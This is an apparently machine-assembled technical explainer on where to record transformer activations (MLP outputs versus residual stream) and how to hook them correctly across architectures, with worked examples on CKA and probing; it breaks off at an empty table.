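# MLP outputs and the residual stream as places to read a transformer's computation

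## What the MLP output and the residual stream are

A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). It then predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. Each layer contains two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (some papers say "feed-forward network"). Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, while the MLP processes each token's vector on its own. Each sublayer computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the token's existing vector. The running sum for each token is the residual stream.

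Researchers who want to know how a model arrives at a prediction record these intermediate vectors, or activations, and look for information in them. They must first choose a site, a named point in the network at which to record. Two common choices are a layer's MLP output, which is the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream, and the residual stream after the layer has finished. Both give one vector of the same length per token per layer, and "the activations at layer 12" could mean either. But a claim such as "the model works out the answer at layer 12" may hold at one site but not the other.

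### The block, step by step

Write h_0 for a token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token before any layer runs, and h_l for the token's residual stream after layer l. One layer, or block, then does the following:

```
h'_l = h_(l-1) + a_l        where  a_l = Attn(LN(h_(l-1)))
h_l  = h'_l + m_l           where  m_l = MLP(LN(h'_l))
```

Here a_l is the attention output and m_l is the MLP output. The sum h'_l is the mid-block stream, and h_l is the block output. Attention also takes the streams of earlier tokens as input, which the notation omits. A write is any vector that a sublayer adds to the stream.

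LN stands for normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. The original version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Llama 2 and many other models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both cases, the sublayer receives a normalised copy and the stream itself stays unnormalised. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that early transformers normalised at the output of each block, whereas modern ones consistently normalise before it, hence the name "pre-normalisation". Some architectures don't follow these equations, for instance because they run attention and MLP in parallel, and recording from them takes extra care.

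The MLP has some internal structure that matters later. Leaving out bias terms:

```
n_l = g(W_in LN(h'_l))
m_l = W_out n_l
```

The matrix W_in expands the normalised stream to a wider vector, typically four times as wide. The function g then acts on each coordinate separately; a simple choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The result n_l holds the neuron activations, and W_out maps them back to the stream's width. Ferrando and colleagues' equations show that m_l is also a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each weighted by its neuron's activation.

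Substituting each layer's equations into the next gives the stream as a single sum:

```
h_l = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + ... + (a_l + m_l)
```

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this picture standard in interpretability research. It treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all layers exchange information. What a sublayer adds stays in the sum unless a later sublayer writes its negative. The paper reports hints that this happens, since some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights and so may erase what they detect.

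The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs have written to the stream. Each has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so there are about 100 neurons for every dimension.

So the block output is a running total, and the MLP output is one term of it, which the MLP computes from the total up to that point. The differences between the two sites all follow from this relationship.

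### A three-layer example

Take a toy model with a two-dimensional stream, ignore normalisation, and follow one token whose embedding is (1, 0).

| Layer | Stream in | Attention output a_l | Mid-block stream h'_l | MLP output m_l | Block output h_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (−1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (2, 4) |

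The embedding (1, 0), the attention writes totaling (−1, 2), and the MLP writes totaling (2, 2) add up to (2, 4), as expected.

In layer 2, the MLP cancels what attention has just added, so the block outputs of layers 1 and 2 are the same. Someone who compares only those outputs might conclude that layer 2 does nothing on this token, but the MLP output shows the cancellation. Block outputs can also make later layers appear to contribute when they don't. The first coordinate is large in all three block outputs, although only the first MLP added to it.

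The MLP computes its write from the total, but the write need not contain the information that the MLP used. Suppose that layer 3's MLP has a single neuron, which adds the two coordinates of its input, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, and whose output vector is (0, 3). The input (2, 1) gives an activation of 1, so the MLP writes (0, 3). This result depends on the input's first coordinate, but the write is zero in that coordinate.

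### Three vectors with similar names

People most often confuse the MLP output m_l, the neuron activations n_l and the block output h_l, partly because of how software names them. TransformerLens is an open-source library for recording and changing activations. Its *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the block output as `hook_out`, with the older name `hook_resid_post`. Here "post" means "after the block", but in discussions of MLPs, "post-activation" means "after the activation function" (the nonlinearity) and refers to n_l. Similarly, `hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream entering the block, while `mlp.hook_pre` is the wide vector inside the MLP before the nonlinearity.

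The neuron activations have a different width from the MLP output m_l and the residual stream h_l, so mistaking them for either one usually shows up in the shape of the data. Mistaking m_l for h_l does not, because they have the same width.

The word "neuron" is ambiguous, since some authors use it for any coordinate of any activation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves it for the values immediately after an elementwise nonlinearity, and explicitly excludes coordinates of the stream and of a layer's output. The paper also distinguishes storage from computation in superposition, where a network represents more features (recognisable properties of the input) than it has dimensions. Superposition in the stream is for storage, as the model packs features it has already computed into a smaller space for later recovery. Neurons are in superposition when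 the MLP computes more features than it has neurons, and the nonlinearity makes the resulting interference harder to analyse. The MLP output seems to fall under storage, since W_out has already packed the features.

### Why single coordinates mean more inside the MLP

The stricter use of "neuron" depends on the idea of a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues say an activation has one when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with individual coordinates. They list the neuron activations as having a privileged basis, and the residual stream and the MLP output as lacking one. It therefore makes sense to ask what coordinate 412 of the neuron activations represents, but there is no particular reason to expect an answer for a coordinate of the residual stream or the MLP output, where features are more likely to lie along directions that mix many coordinates.

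The argument is short. Take any rotation matrix Q, and multiply by Q every embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream. The stream h becomes Qh, and each MLP output m_l becomes Qm_l. Now compensate in every matrix that takes its input from the stream, by replacing W_in with W_in Q^T, where the transpose Q^T undoes the rotation. RMSNorm only divides by a multiple of the vector's length, which a rotation leaves alone, so normalising Qh gives the same result as normalising h and then rotating:

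```
W_in Q^T RMSNorm(Qh) = W_in Q^T Q RMSNorm(h) = W_in RMSNorm(h)
```

Every neuron therefore gets the same input as before, and the model makes the same predictions, although the coordinates of the stream and of every MLP output have changed. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* and use it to compress models. The rotation has to be the same everywhere, from the embeddings through all layers to the output matrix, because, as *ARO* (2026) points out, attention and MLP outputs all go into the same sum.

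The symmetry holds only after one folds the normalisation's learned per-coordinate scales into the next matrix. LayerNorm's mean subtraction also singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that placing a normalisation with learned scales after the sublayer breaks the symmetry.

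The neuron activations can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). The results differ, so a rotation here changes what the network computes.

Trained models do not quite follow this theory. Tim Dettmers found that certain stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the basis were arbitrary, large features should spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 stream dimensions, they found 20 to 60 outlier dimensions in a typical layer. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause by training a model with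 a normalisation unaffected by rotation, and that model also had outliers. When they randomly rotated the trained model, its loss barely changed.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the sublayers. These models performed as well as the baseline, but the outliers were gone from the stream. The remaining candidate cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each stored weight and so treats the coordinate axes as special. They attributed the outliers to Adam only tentatively. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. Its 12-million-parameter models had no privileged basis in the stream when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. Those models are small, but *S2D* (2026) reviews several other lines of evidence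 and also treats the extreme magnitudes as a by-product of the optimiser that the model does not need.

A coordinate that stands out in the residual stream may therefore reflect the training algorithm more than any meaning. This is a reason for caution about single coordinates and about measurements that a few very large values can dominate.

### How far the additive view goes

Four tools recur in work on both sites:

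- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a verb, from a model's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.
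- The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate state of the stream, to read it as a prediction of the next token.
- Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run and measures how the output changes.

People often justify using such tools on the stream by saying that the stream is linear, and Elhage and colleagues write of its "deeply linear structure". John Hewitt objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, where he asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. He accepts that it is a linear combination of the sublayer outputs, with every weight equal to 1. But he finds this too weak to be useful, because the current state of any network is a linear combination of its layer outputs so far. In a network without residual connections, the weight is 1 on the latest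 output and 0 on the rest.

Adding a vector v to the stream at some layer generally does not change the later stream by v, or by any simple function of v, so linearity does not give researchers the forecast they would like. Every later sublayer recomputes its write from the altered stream, through a normalisation and a nonlinearity, and attention brings in other tokens as well. The toy model shows the effect of the MLP's nonlinearity alone. Adding (−1, 0) to the block output of layer 2, with layer 3's attention output held fixed, gives the neuron in layer 3 an input of (1, 1). The neuron outputs zero, so the final stream is (1, 1), whereas simple addition predicts (1, 4). Adding (−2, 0) instead gives a final stream of (0, 1). The first change moved the final stream by (−1, −3) and the second by (−2, −3), so doubling the intervention did not double its effect.

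Part of Hewitt's objection depends on the architecture. He writes the MLP with a normalisation at its end, and concludes that its output is not even linear in the neuron activations. The pre-normalisation block above has no normalisation between W_out and the stream, so its m_l is exactly linear in n_l (up to a bias). His main point holds in either case.

It is less clear how much the two sides disagree. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinearity stops them from linearising through MLP layers, and that their account of linear reads leaves out layer normalisation. Hewitt mostly objects to others inferring from an additive architecture that the logit lens or steering (adding a vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour) is valid. He grants that additive interventions often work to some extent, and suggests that residual connections make it easier for training to find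 functions that use the additive flow. He asks people to judge each method by its own results, which seems right.

The additive view still gives an exact account of a run that has already happened. Given the recorded activations, the block output equals the embedding plus the listed writes. Ferrando and colleagues split each output score in the same way, into direct contributions from the embedding, every attention head and every MLP. If the model has a final normalisation, this works as long as its scaling factor is held at the value it took in that run. One can therefore say exactly what the layer 12 MLP added on a given input, and what that addition contributed directly to a given score. One cannot tell from the sum what the model would have done if that MLP had added something else, because the later terms would have changed too. Finding that out requires running the model again with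 the change in place.

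## Recording the right activations

The block output equals the embedding plus all the writes only if the vectors are recorded at the right points. A vector from the wrong layer, or from the wrong side of a normalisation, still has the expected shape and raises no error. In the standard block, checking that the mid-block stream plus the MLP output equals the block output catches most of these mistakes.

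### Hooks and their names

Most researchers record activations with hooks. A hook is a function that PyTorch, the software library in which most of these models run, calls each time a chosen module runs, passing it the module's input and output. Open models usually come from Hugging Face's `transformers` library. In its Llama and Qwen2 code, each layer has a submodule `mlp` whose output is m_l, and the layer's own output is h_l. No module returns the mid-block stream, but it is the input to the normalisation before the MLP, which these models call `post_attention_layernorm`. This code records all three vectors and adds them up:

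```
saved = {}

def keep(name, x):
    x = x[0] if isinstance(x, tuple) else x
    saved[name] = x.detach().clone()

block = model.model.layers[12]
block.post_attention_layernorm.register_forward_pre_hook(
    lambda module, args: keep("mid", args))
block.mlp.register_forward_hook(
    lambda module, args, out: keep("mlp", out))
block.register_forward_hook(
    lambda module, args, out: keep("post", out))

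model(**inputs)
error = (saved["mid"] + saved["mlp"] - saved["post"]).abs().max()
```

The `clone` call copies the tensor in case later code overwrites it, and `detach` keeps PyTorch from holding the whole computation in memory for gradients. When a module returns several objects, `keep` takes the first.

TransformerLens has its own names for the same points, each with the prefix `blocks.{l}.`:

| Site | TransformerLens 3 | Older name | Hugging Face, Llama and Qwen2 |
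|---|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the block | `hook_in` | `hook_resid_pre` | input of `layers[l]` |
| Mid-block stream | `ln2.hook_in` | `hook_resid_mid` | input of `post_attention_layernorm` |
| MLP output | `mlp.hook_out` | `hook_mlp_out` | output of `layers[l].mlp` |
| Block output | `hook_out` | `hook_resid_post` | output of `layers[l]` |

The TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent about the mid-block stream. The model-structure guide gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out`. That can't be right, because `hook_resid_mid` is the stream after attention's output has been added, and `hook_attn_out` is that output alone. The alias map in the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* points `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`, which is the correct tensor for a standard block. Anyone who followed the guide would record a_l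 instead of the mid-block stream, and adding the MLP output m_l to it would not give h_l.

The library version used to make a recording also matters. Version 3 of TransformerLens wraps the Hugging Face model, whereas earlier versions reimplemented every architecture in a class called `HookedTransformer`. By default, that class also alters the weights as it loads them. In models with LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean from every write to the residual stream. This doesn't change the predictions, but it shifts both the MLP output and the block output relative to Hugging Face's values. The MLP output still adds correctly into the block output in both kinds of recording, so checking that sum won't reveal the mismatch if someone trains a probe on one kind and applies it to the other.

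### How closely the two sides should agree

In 32-bit precision, the sum of the recordings should differ from the block output by around a millionth of the values involved. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. For these models, repeating the addition in bfloat16 should normally give the block output exactly, while converting the recordings to 32 bits before adding them leaves a rounding error of up to 0.4% in each coordinate.

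A few residual stream coordinates can be far larger than the rest, so the tolerance should be relative to each coordinate's size. An error of 2 is ordinary rounding on a coordinate near 1,000 but a clear failure on one near 1.

The mid-block stream needs its own hook. If someone computes it as the block output minus the MLP output, the check that the mid-block stream plus the MLP output equals the block output will pass no matter what they recorded. It will also pass if all three vectors come from the same wrong layer, so layer numbers need a separate check.

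### Layer numbers and the last hidden state

Many people skip hooks and use Hugging Face's `hidden_states` output, which contains the residual stream at every layer. For a model with L layers it has L + 1 entries, because entry 0 is the embedding. Entry 12 is therefore the stream after the twelfth layer, which is `layers[11]` counting from zero.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, checked the `transformers` source (version 5.19.0) and found that in Qwen2 and Llama the last entry is taken after the model's final RMSNorm, while the earlier entries hold the raw residual stream. This hardly affects the paper's results, because only one of the layers it chose was the last, but a plot over all layers would end with a point on a different scale from the others. A hook on the last layer gives the raw vector, and applying the final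 RMSNorm to it should reproduce the last entry.

The layer labels in TransformerLens are also easy to misread. Its helper `accumulated_resid` labels each state by the layer it enters, so `1_pre` is the block output of layer 0, and an eight-layer model gives nine states. According to *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), this and the other helper methods need a `HookedTransformer`, so users of the newer wrapper should rely only on the stored tensors.

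Some papers number every change to the stream instead of every layer. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained structural probes, which are linear maps fitted to make the distance between two words' vectors match their distance in the sentence's syntax tree. They count 26 "checkpoints" in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and 29 in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Their probes did best at checkpoint 16 in GPT-2 and checkpoint 8 in GPT-J. Both are in the eighth block, but the GPT-2 checkpoint is mid-block, so recording only block outputs would have missed the peak.

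Vigneaux and colleagues also compared recording the raw stream with recording the normalised copy that the next sublayer receives. In GPT-2 the choice made almost no difference. The best probe recovered 77.6% of the tree's edges from the raw stream and 77.4% from the normalised copies. The probe's matrix can absorb most of what LayerNorm does, including the mean subtraction and the learned scales. It can't absorb the division by each token's own standard deviation, but that apparently matters little here. The result probably doesn't extend to measurements that depend directly on vector length.

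### Where the normalisation sits

BERT, a widely studied text encoder from 2018, normalises after each addition:

```
h'_l = LN(h_(l-1) + a_l)
h_l  = LN(h'_l + m_l)
```

Each LN here has its own learned weights. The MLP output is still a well-defined vector, but the block output is no longer a sum of writes, because every normalisation rescales everything already in the stream. The correct check applies the block's second LayerNorm to h'_l + m_l before comparing the result with h_l. In each layer of Hugging Face's BERT, the submodule `output` performs the MLP's second matrix multiplication, the addition and the normalisation, so a hook on it records h_l. A hook on `output.dense` records the MLP output.

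Researchers still build models that normalise after adding the attention result for experiments. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers of this kind without MLPs. They hooked the layer module to record the normalised stream and the attention submodule to record what attention adds to the stream. In five pretrained models, they hooked only the block output. These models include Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, which place their normalisations differently from Llama, but the block output is the same module in all five, so it is easier to record consistently across models.

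Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 normalise the MLP's result before adding it:

```
h_l = h'_l + RMSNorm(MLP(...))
```

The MLP output m_l is the normalised vector, rather than the raw output of the `mlp` module, because the normalised vector is what gets added to the stream. Suppose the mid-block stream is (1, 1) and the module returns (3, 4). With learned scales of 1, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13), so the block output is about (1.85, 2.13). Using the raw output from a hook on the module would give (4, 5) instead. The raw vector's length is also almost useless for measuring how much the MLP adds, because RMSNorm divides that length out and the learned scales set a new one.

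In Hugging Face's code for these models, the MLP's write to the residual stream is the output of `post_feedforward_layernorm`. In Llama, `post_attention_layernorm` normalises the mid-block stream for the MLP, but in Gemma and OLMo 2 it normalises attention's output before the addition, so the code above would record the raw attention output as "mid". In Gemma, the mid-block stream is the input of `pre_feedforward_layernorm`. OLMo 2 has no normalisation before the MLP, so its mid-block stream is the input of `mlp`.

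Library developers also have to handle this case by case. The change history of TransformerLens (*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*) includes a fix for OLMo 2's normalisation after attention and the MLP. The current version lets the code for each architecture redirect a name such as `hook_attn_out` to the normalised vector. It is easy to check whether someone has done this for a given model by adding up the tensors.

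BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, has an ordinary pre-normalisation block, but its `mlp` module takes the mid-block stream as a second argument and adds it before returning. The module's output is therefore h_l, and the MLP's write is the output of its last matrix, `dense_4h_to_h`.

### Parallel blocks and mixtures of experts

GPT-J and the Pythia models compute attention and the MLP side by side from the same input:

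```
h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + m_l
```

Models that run attention and the MLP in parallel have no mid-block stream. One can compute h_(l-1) + a_l afterwards, but no part of the model receives that vector. The MLP can't use what attention writes in the same layer, because that output only becomes available in the next layer. The check on the recorded activations becomes block input + attention output + MLP output = block output.

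GPT-J feeds one normalised copy of the stream to both sublayers. Pythia has two normalisations, and Hugging Face again calls the second `post_attention_layernorm`, although its input is the stream entering the block. Pythia keeps its layers under `model.gpt_neox.layers`, so the code above stops with an error. If the path is corrected, the code runs without an error but saves the block input as the mid-block stream. The function `block_hooks`, listed in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, returns the hook names available on a given block. Checking these names is safer than assuming that every block has the same ones.

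In a mixture-of-experts layer, many MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP. A small router network picks a few experts for each token. The layer adds to the residual stream the sum of their outputs, weighted by the router's scores, plus the output of any shared expert that runs on every token. A hook on one expert records outputs only for the tokens routed to it, usually before the weighting. Some models also include layers with ordinary MLPs, such as the first three layers of DeepSeek-V3.

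### Models with several residual streams

Some recent designs replace the single running sum. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, describe hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams per token and mix them with learned weights. In a general form, with n streams s_1 to s_n and a sublayer F:

```
h    = c_1 s_1 + ... + c_n s_n
s'_i = A_i1 s_1 + ... + A_in s_n + b_i F(h)
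```

The sublayer receives the weighted combination h. Each stream then becomes a mixture of the old streams plus its own multiple of the sublayer's output. With one stream and every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual update. A variant called manifold-constrained hyper-connections restricts the mixing weights.

Zheng and colleagues' own design, Multi-Gate Residuals, also combines the streams into one input but updates each stream with a gate β_i between 0 and 1:

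```
s'_i = (1 - β_i) s_i + β_i F(h)
```

The model computes the gates from the streams, so they differ from token to token. Earlier writes now fade with each update. If a stream's gate is 0.2 at each of the next ten updates, about 11% of a write remains (0.8 to the tenth power). Adding up the MLP outputs of all layers therefore no longer gives their share of the stream, and calculating that share also requires a record of every gate. Zheng and colleagues tested the design on models of up to 770 million parameters, which they trained from scratch.

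In Attention Residuals, each layer receives a weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs instead of their running sum, and the weights depend on the input.

In such models, "the residual stream" could mean the full stack of streams, the combined vector h that a sublayer receives, or one particular stream. The full stack is closest to the usual meaning because it holds everything that one layer passes to the next. The combined vector has the usual width and is easier to probe, but a probe that finds nothing there may be missing information that is weighted out at this layer and included at a later one.

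This issue already arises with Google's Gemma 3n, released in 2025. It uses a design called AltUp, which keeps several streams and runs each layer's main computation on one of them, the active stream. In TransformerLens, `hook_out` and `hook_resid_post` are two names for the same tensor on an ordinary block. On an AltUp block, `hook_out` is the full stack of streams and `hook_resid_post` is only the active stream. A paper that reports results for Gemma 3n's residual stream should state which of these it used.

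### Hooks that never run

A hook on the correct module can still record nothing if the model's code bypasses that module. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, encountered this problem when overwriting activations in vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and a written instruction. For most models, they hooked the layer's output. SmolVLA, however, alternates between running a language model and an action network, and its code calls each layer's attention and MLP directly without calling the layer module. A hook on the layer would have changed nothing, so they hooked the MLP instead.

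As a result, setting a layer's output to zero has a different effect in SmolVLA than in X-VLA, one of the other models. In X-VLA it wipes out everything in the stream up to that point, and the success rate fell to 0% on all four sets of tasks. In SmolVLA it removes a single MLP write, and success fell from 87.6% to 76.5% on one set and from 41.2% to 19.2% on another. These numbers don't show that SmolVLA copes better with losing a layer, because, as Grant and colleagues point out, their SmolVLA interventions leave the rest of the stream intact.

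One of their main comparisons calls for the same caution. When they inserted activations from one task while the robot faced another, π0.5 followed the inserted task 99.6% of the time and SmolVLA did so 52.1% of the time. They attribute the gap to SmolVLA's alternating design. But they replaced the whole residual stream in one model and only MLP outputs in the other, which could explain part of the gap.

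To confirm that their hooks worked, Grant and colleagues ran the models with hooks that changed nothing and got the same actions as without hooks. A hook that never runs would also pass this test. A better test is to make a large change, such as replacing the vector with zeros, and check that the model's output changes. When they inserted activations from another task into ACT, a small model they used as a control, not a single bit of the output changed. A disconnected hook would produce the same result, and they rightly don't count it as evidence about whether tasks transfer.

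The full residual stream can be read and changed even when the layer module is inaccessible. One SmolVLA experiment recorded the mid-block stream h'_l at the input of the normalisation before the MLP, then added the MLP output to get the block output. To set the block output to a vector t, a hook replaces the MLP output with t − h'_l, and the model's own addition then produces t.

| Architecture | Block output | MLP output | Check |
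|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalisation (GPT-2, Llama, Qwen2) | layer output | output of `mlp` | mid-block stream + MLP output = block output |
| BERT | layer output, already normalised | output of `output.dense` | LayerNorm(mid-block stream + MLP output) = block output |
| Gemma 2 and 3, OLMo 2 | layer output | output of `post_feedforward_layernorm` | as for pre-normalisation |
| BLOOM | layer output | output of `mlp.dense_4h_to_h` | as for pre-normalisation |
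| Parallel (GPT-J, Pythia) | layer output | output of `mlp` | block input + attention output + MLP output = block output |
| Mixture of experts | layer output | weighted sum over experts, plus any shared expert | as for the block's normalisation type |
| Several or gated streams | full stack of streams | the MLP's result, with its weight or gate for each stream | recompute each stream from the update rule |
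| Layer module bypassed (SmolVLA) | mid-block stream + MLP output | output of `mlp` | make a large change and confirm that the model's output moves |

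## Why the two sites give different curves across layers

When researchers plot a measurement against layer number, the curve can look very different at the two sites even if every recording is correct. Much of the difference arises because the residual stream is a running total, so its value after layer 20 will resemble its value after layer 19 unless layer 20 adds something large. The MLP outputs of the two layers need not be similar, since layer 20's MLP output doesn't include layer 19's.

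### Similarity from addition alone

CKA, or centered kernel alignment, is a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are. Run n inputs through a model, stack the vectors from one layer into a matrix X with one row per input, and do the same for another layer to get Y. After subtracting each column's mean,

```
CKA(X, Y) = ||Y^T X||² / (||X^T X|| · ||Y^T Y||)
```

where ||·|| is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it stays the same if someone rotates either set of vectors or multiplies it by a constant.

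Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, work out what CKA gives in an ideal case. The stream starts at zero, and layer l adds an update u_l, which is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs. The updates have the same covariance matrix Σ at every layer and no correlation between layers, so CKA between any two different updates is 0. Now take the streams after layers i and j, with i below j. The stream at j is the stream at i plus later updates that are uncorrelated with it, so their covariance is just that of the part they share:

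```
Cov(h_i, h_i) = iΣ     Cov(h_j, h_j) = jΣ     Cov(h_i, h_j) = iΣ

CKA(h_i, h_j) = i² ||Σ||² / (i ||Σ|| · j ||Σ||) = i/j
```

Every layer in this model adds the same amount of new material, but CKA between neighbouring block outputs is 0.5 for layers 1 and 2 and 0.97 for layers 31 and 32. The curve rises steeply and then levels off just below 1, which could wrongly suggest that the late layers do very little.

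Gahtan and colleagues condense all these similarities into one number, the effective depth. Their formula simplifies to 1 divided by the average CKA over all L² ordered pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. If the layers had nothing in common, the effective depth would be L, and if they were all the same, it would be 1. In the ideal case, the values of i/j for all pairs with i below j add up to L(L − 1)/4, so

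```
effective depth = L² / (L + 2 · L(L-1)/4) = 2L/(L+1)
```

With 32 layers, the model's effective depth is 1.94 when measured on the block outputs, and it stays below 2 however many layers the model has. The effective depth of the same 32-layer model is 32 when measured on the updates.

Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, behaves in much the same way. If an update is at right angles to the stream and r times as long, the cosine between the old and new streams is 1/sqrt(1 + r²). An update 30% as long as the stream therefore gives a cosine of 0.96. In the ideal case, the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, and the twelfth layer's update is about 30% as long as the stream.

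*Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the residual stream at consecutive layers of OPT-175B, from the second layer on. Updates at right angles to the stream would produce this value if they were 14% as long as the stream. Liu and colleagues also compared the lengths directly and found that the stream was much longer than the vectors that attention and the MLP added to it. They attribute the stream's slow change to this difference in length.

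### A class signal in six layers

Addition also affects how well a probe can recover a property. In a simple example, the stream has one dimension and there are two equally common classes, such as singular and plural subjects. The stream starts at zero, and each of six layers adds independent noise with variance 1. Layer 2 also adds +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and layer 5 removes 0.6 of that signal.

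The best classifier uses the number's sign. Its accuracy is Φ(s/σ), where s is the size of the signal, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Layer | Signal in the write | Accuracy from the write | Signal in the stream | Noise variance in the stream | Accuracy from the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 1 | 2 | 76% |
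| 3 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 4 | 69% |
| 5 | −0.6 | 73% | 0.4 | 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 0.4 | 6 | 56% |

The curve for the writes has two separate peaks. The curve for the stream jumps at layer 2, declines slowly, and drops at layer 5. Layers 3 and 4 write nothing about the class, but it can still be read from their block outputs because the sum includes layer 2's write. The decline from 76% to 69% comes from noise that these layers add, so it isn't evidence of anything they do with the class.

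Layer 5's MLP output carries information about the class because it erases the signal that layer 2 wrote to the stream. Its signal has the opposite sign to layer 2's, so a new probe trained on it reaches 73% accuracy, while the probe from layer 2 would be right only 27% of the time. Probe accuracy on the stream falls by 12 points at layer 5, but a researcher who saw only the 73% might think the layer was adding information about the class.

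The stream can also give higher accuracy than any single write. Suppose that each of the six layers writes 0.3 of the class signal, again with independent noise of variance 1. Each write then gives 62% accuracy, so the curve for the writes is flat. In the stream, the signal adds up to 0.3l after l layers, while the noise's standard deviation grows only as the square root of l. Accuracy therefore climbs from 62% at layer 1 to a peak of 77% at layer 6, even though layer 6 writes no more of the signal than any other layer.

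The example has only one dimension, but a real stream has thousands, and later layers may write most of their output in directions that don't interfere with the class. If layers 3 and 4 did so here, the stream's accuracy would stay at 76%. A probe can also use one direction to remove noise from another. If layer 1 had also written its noise into a second coordinate, a probe on layer 2's block output could subtract that coordinate from the first and get back to 84%. Finally, a layer that seems to erase the class may instead have moved it to another direction.

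In the example, the class can be read correctly from layer 5's input at most 69% of the time, but from its write 73% of the time. No computation on that input alone could produce such a write, so a real layer would have to get the extra information from other directions in the stream, or from other tokens through attention. The example shows that the two curves can differ in these ways, but only probing experiments can establish what happens for a real property.

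### How real models differ from the ideal case

Gahtan and colleagues measured effective depth in sixteen language models with 6 to 64 layers. They used models from the Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen3.5 families, as well as Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model and averaged each layer's block output over the tokens of a passage. In fifteen of the models, effective depth was 21% to 44% below the ideal value of 2L/(L + 1). For example, the 32-layer OLMo-2-7B had an effective depth of 1.15, compared with an ideal of 1.94. Gemma 3 12B had an effective depth of 2.30, above its ideal of 1.96.

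OLMo-2-7B's effective depth divided by its number of layers is 0.036. Gahtan and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that the model uses only 4% of its depth, since even the ideal case gives 0.06.

Gahtan and colleagues also measured nine of the architectures with random weights. The ratio of effective depth to number of layers differed by at most 0.018 between the trained and untrained versions, so they conclude that architecture and initialisation largely set the ratio's order of magnitude. That seems right, but dividing by the number of layers makes the effect of training look smaller than it is. Qwen3.5-2B, with 24 layers, has an effective depth of 1.08 when trained and 1.51 with random weights. The lowest possible value is 1 and the ideal case gives 1.92, so the difference covers nearly half of that range. Llama 3.1 8B differs in the other direction, with 1.47 when trained and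 1.11 with random weights. Five random seeds gave nearly identical values in each of the seven architectures where they were tried, so these differences don't come from the choice of seed.

The comparison between block outputs and updates covers six models. Each effective depth below is the model's ratio multiplied by its number of layers. Relative size is the length of the update divided by the length of the residual stream, averaged over layers.

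| Model | Layers | Effective depth, block outputs | Effective depth, updates | CKA of neighbouring block outputs | CKA of neighbouring updates | Relative size of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
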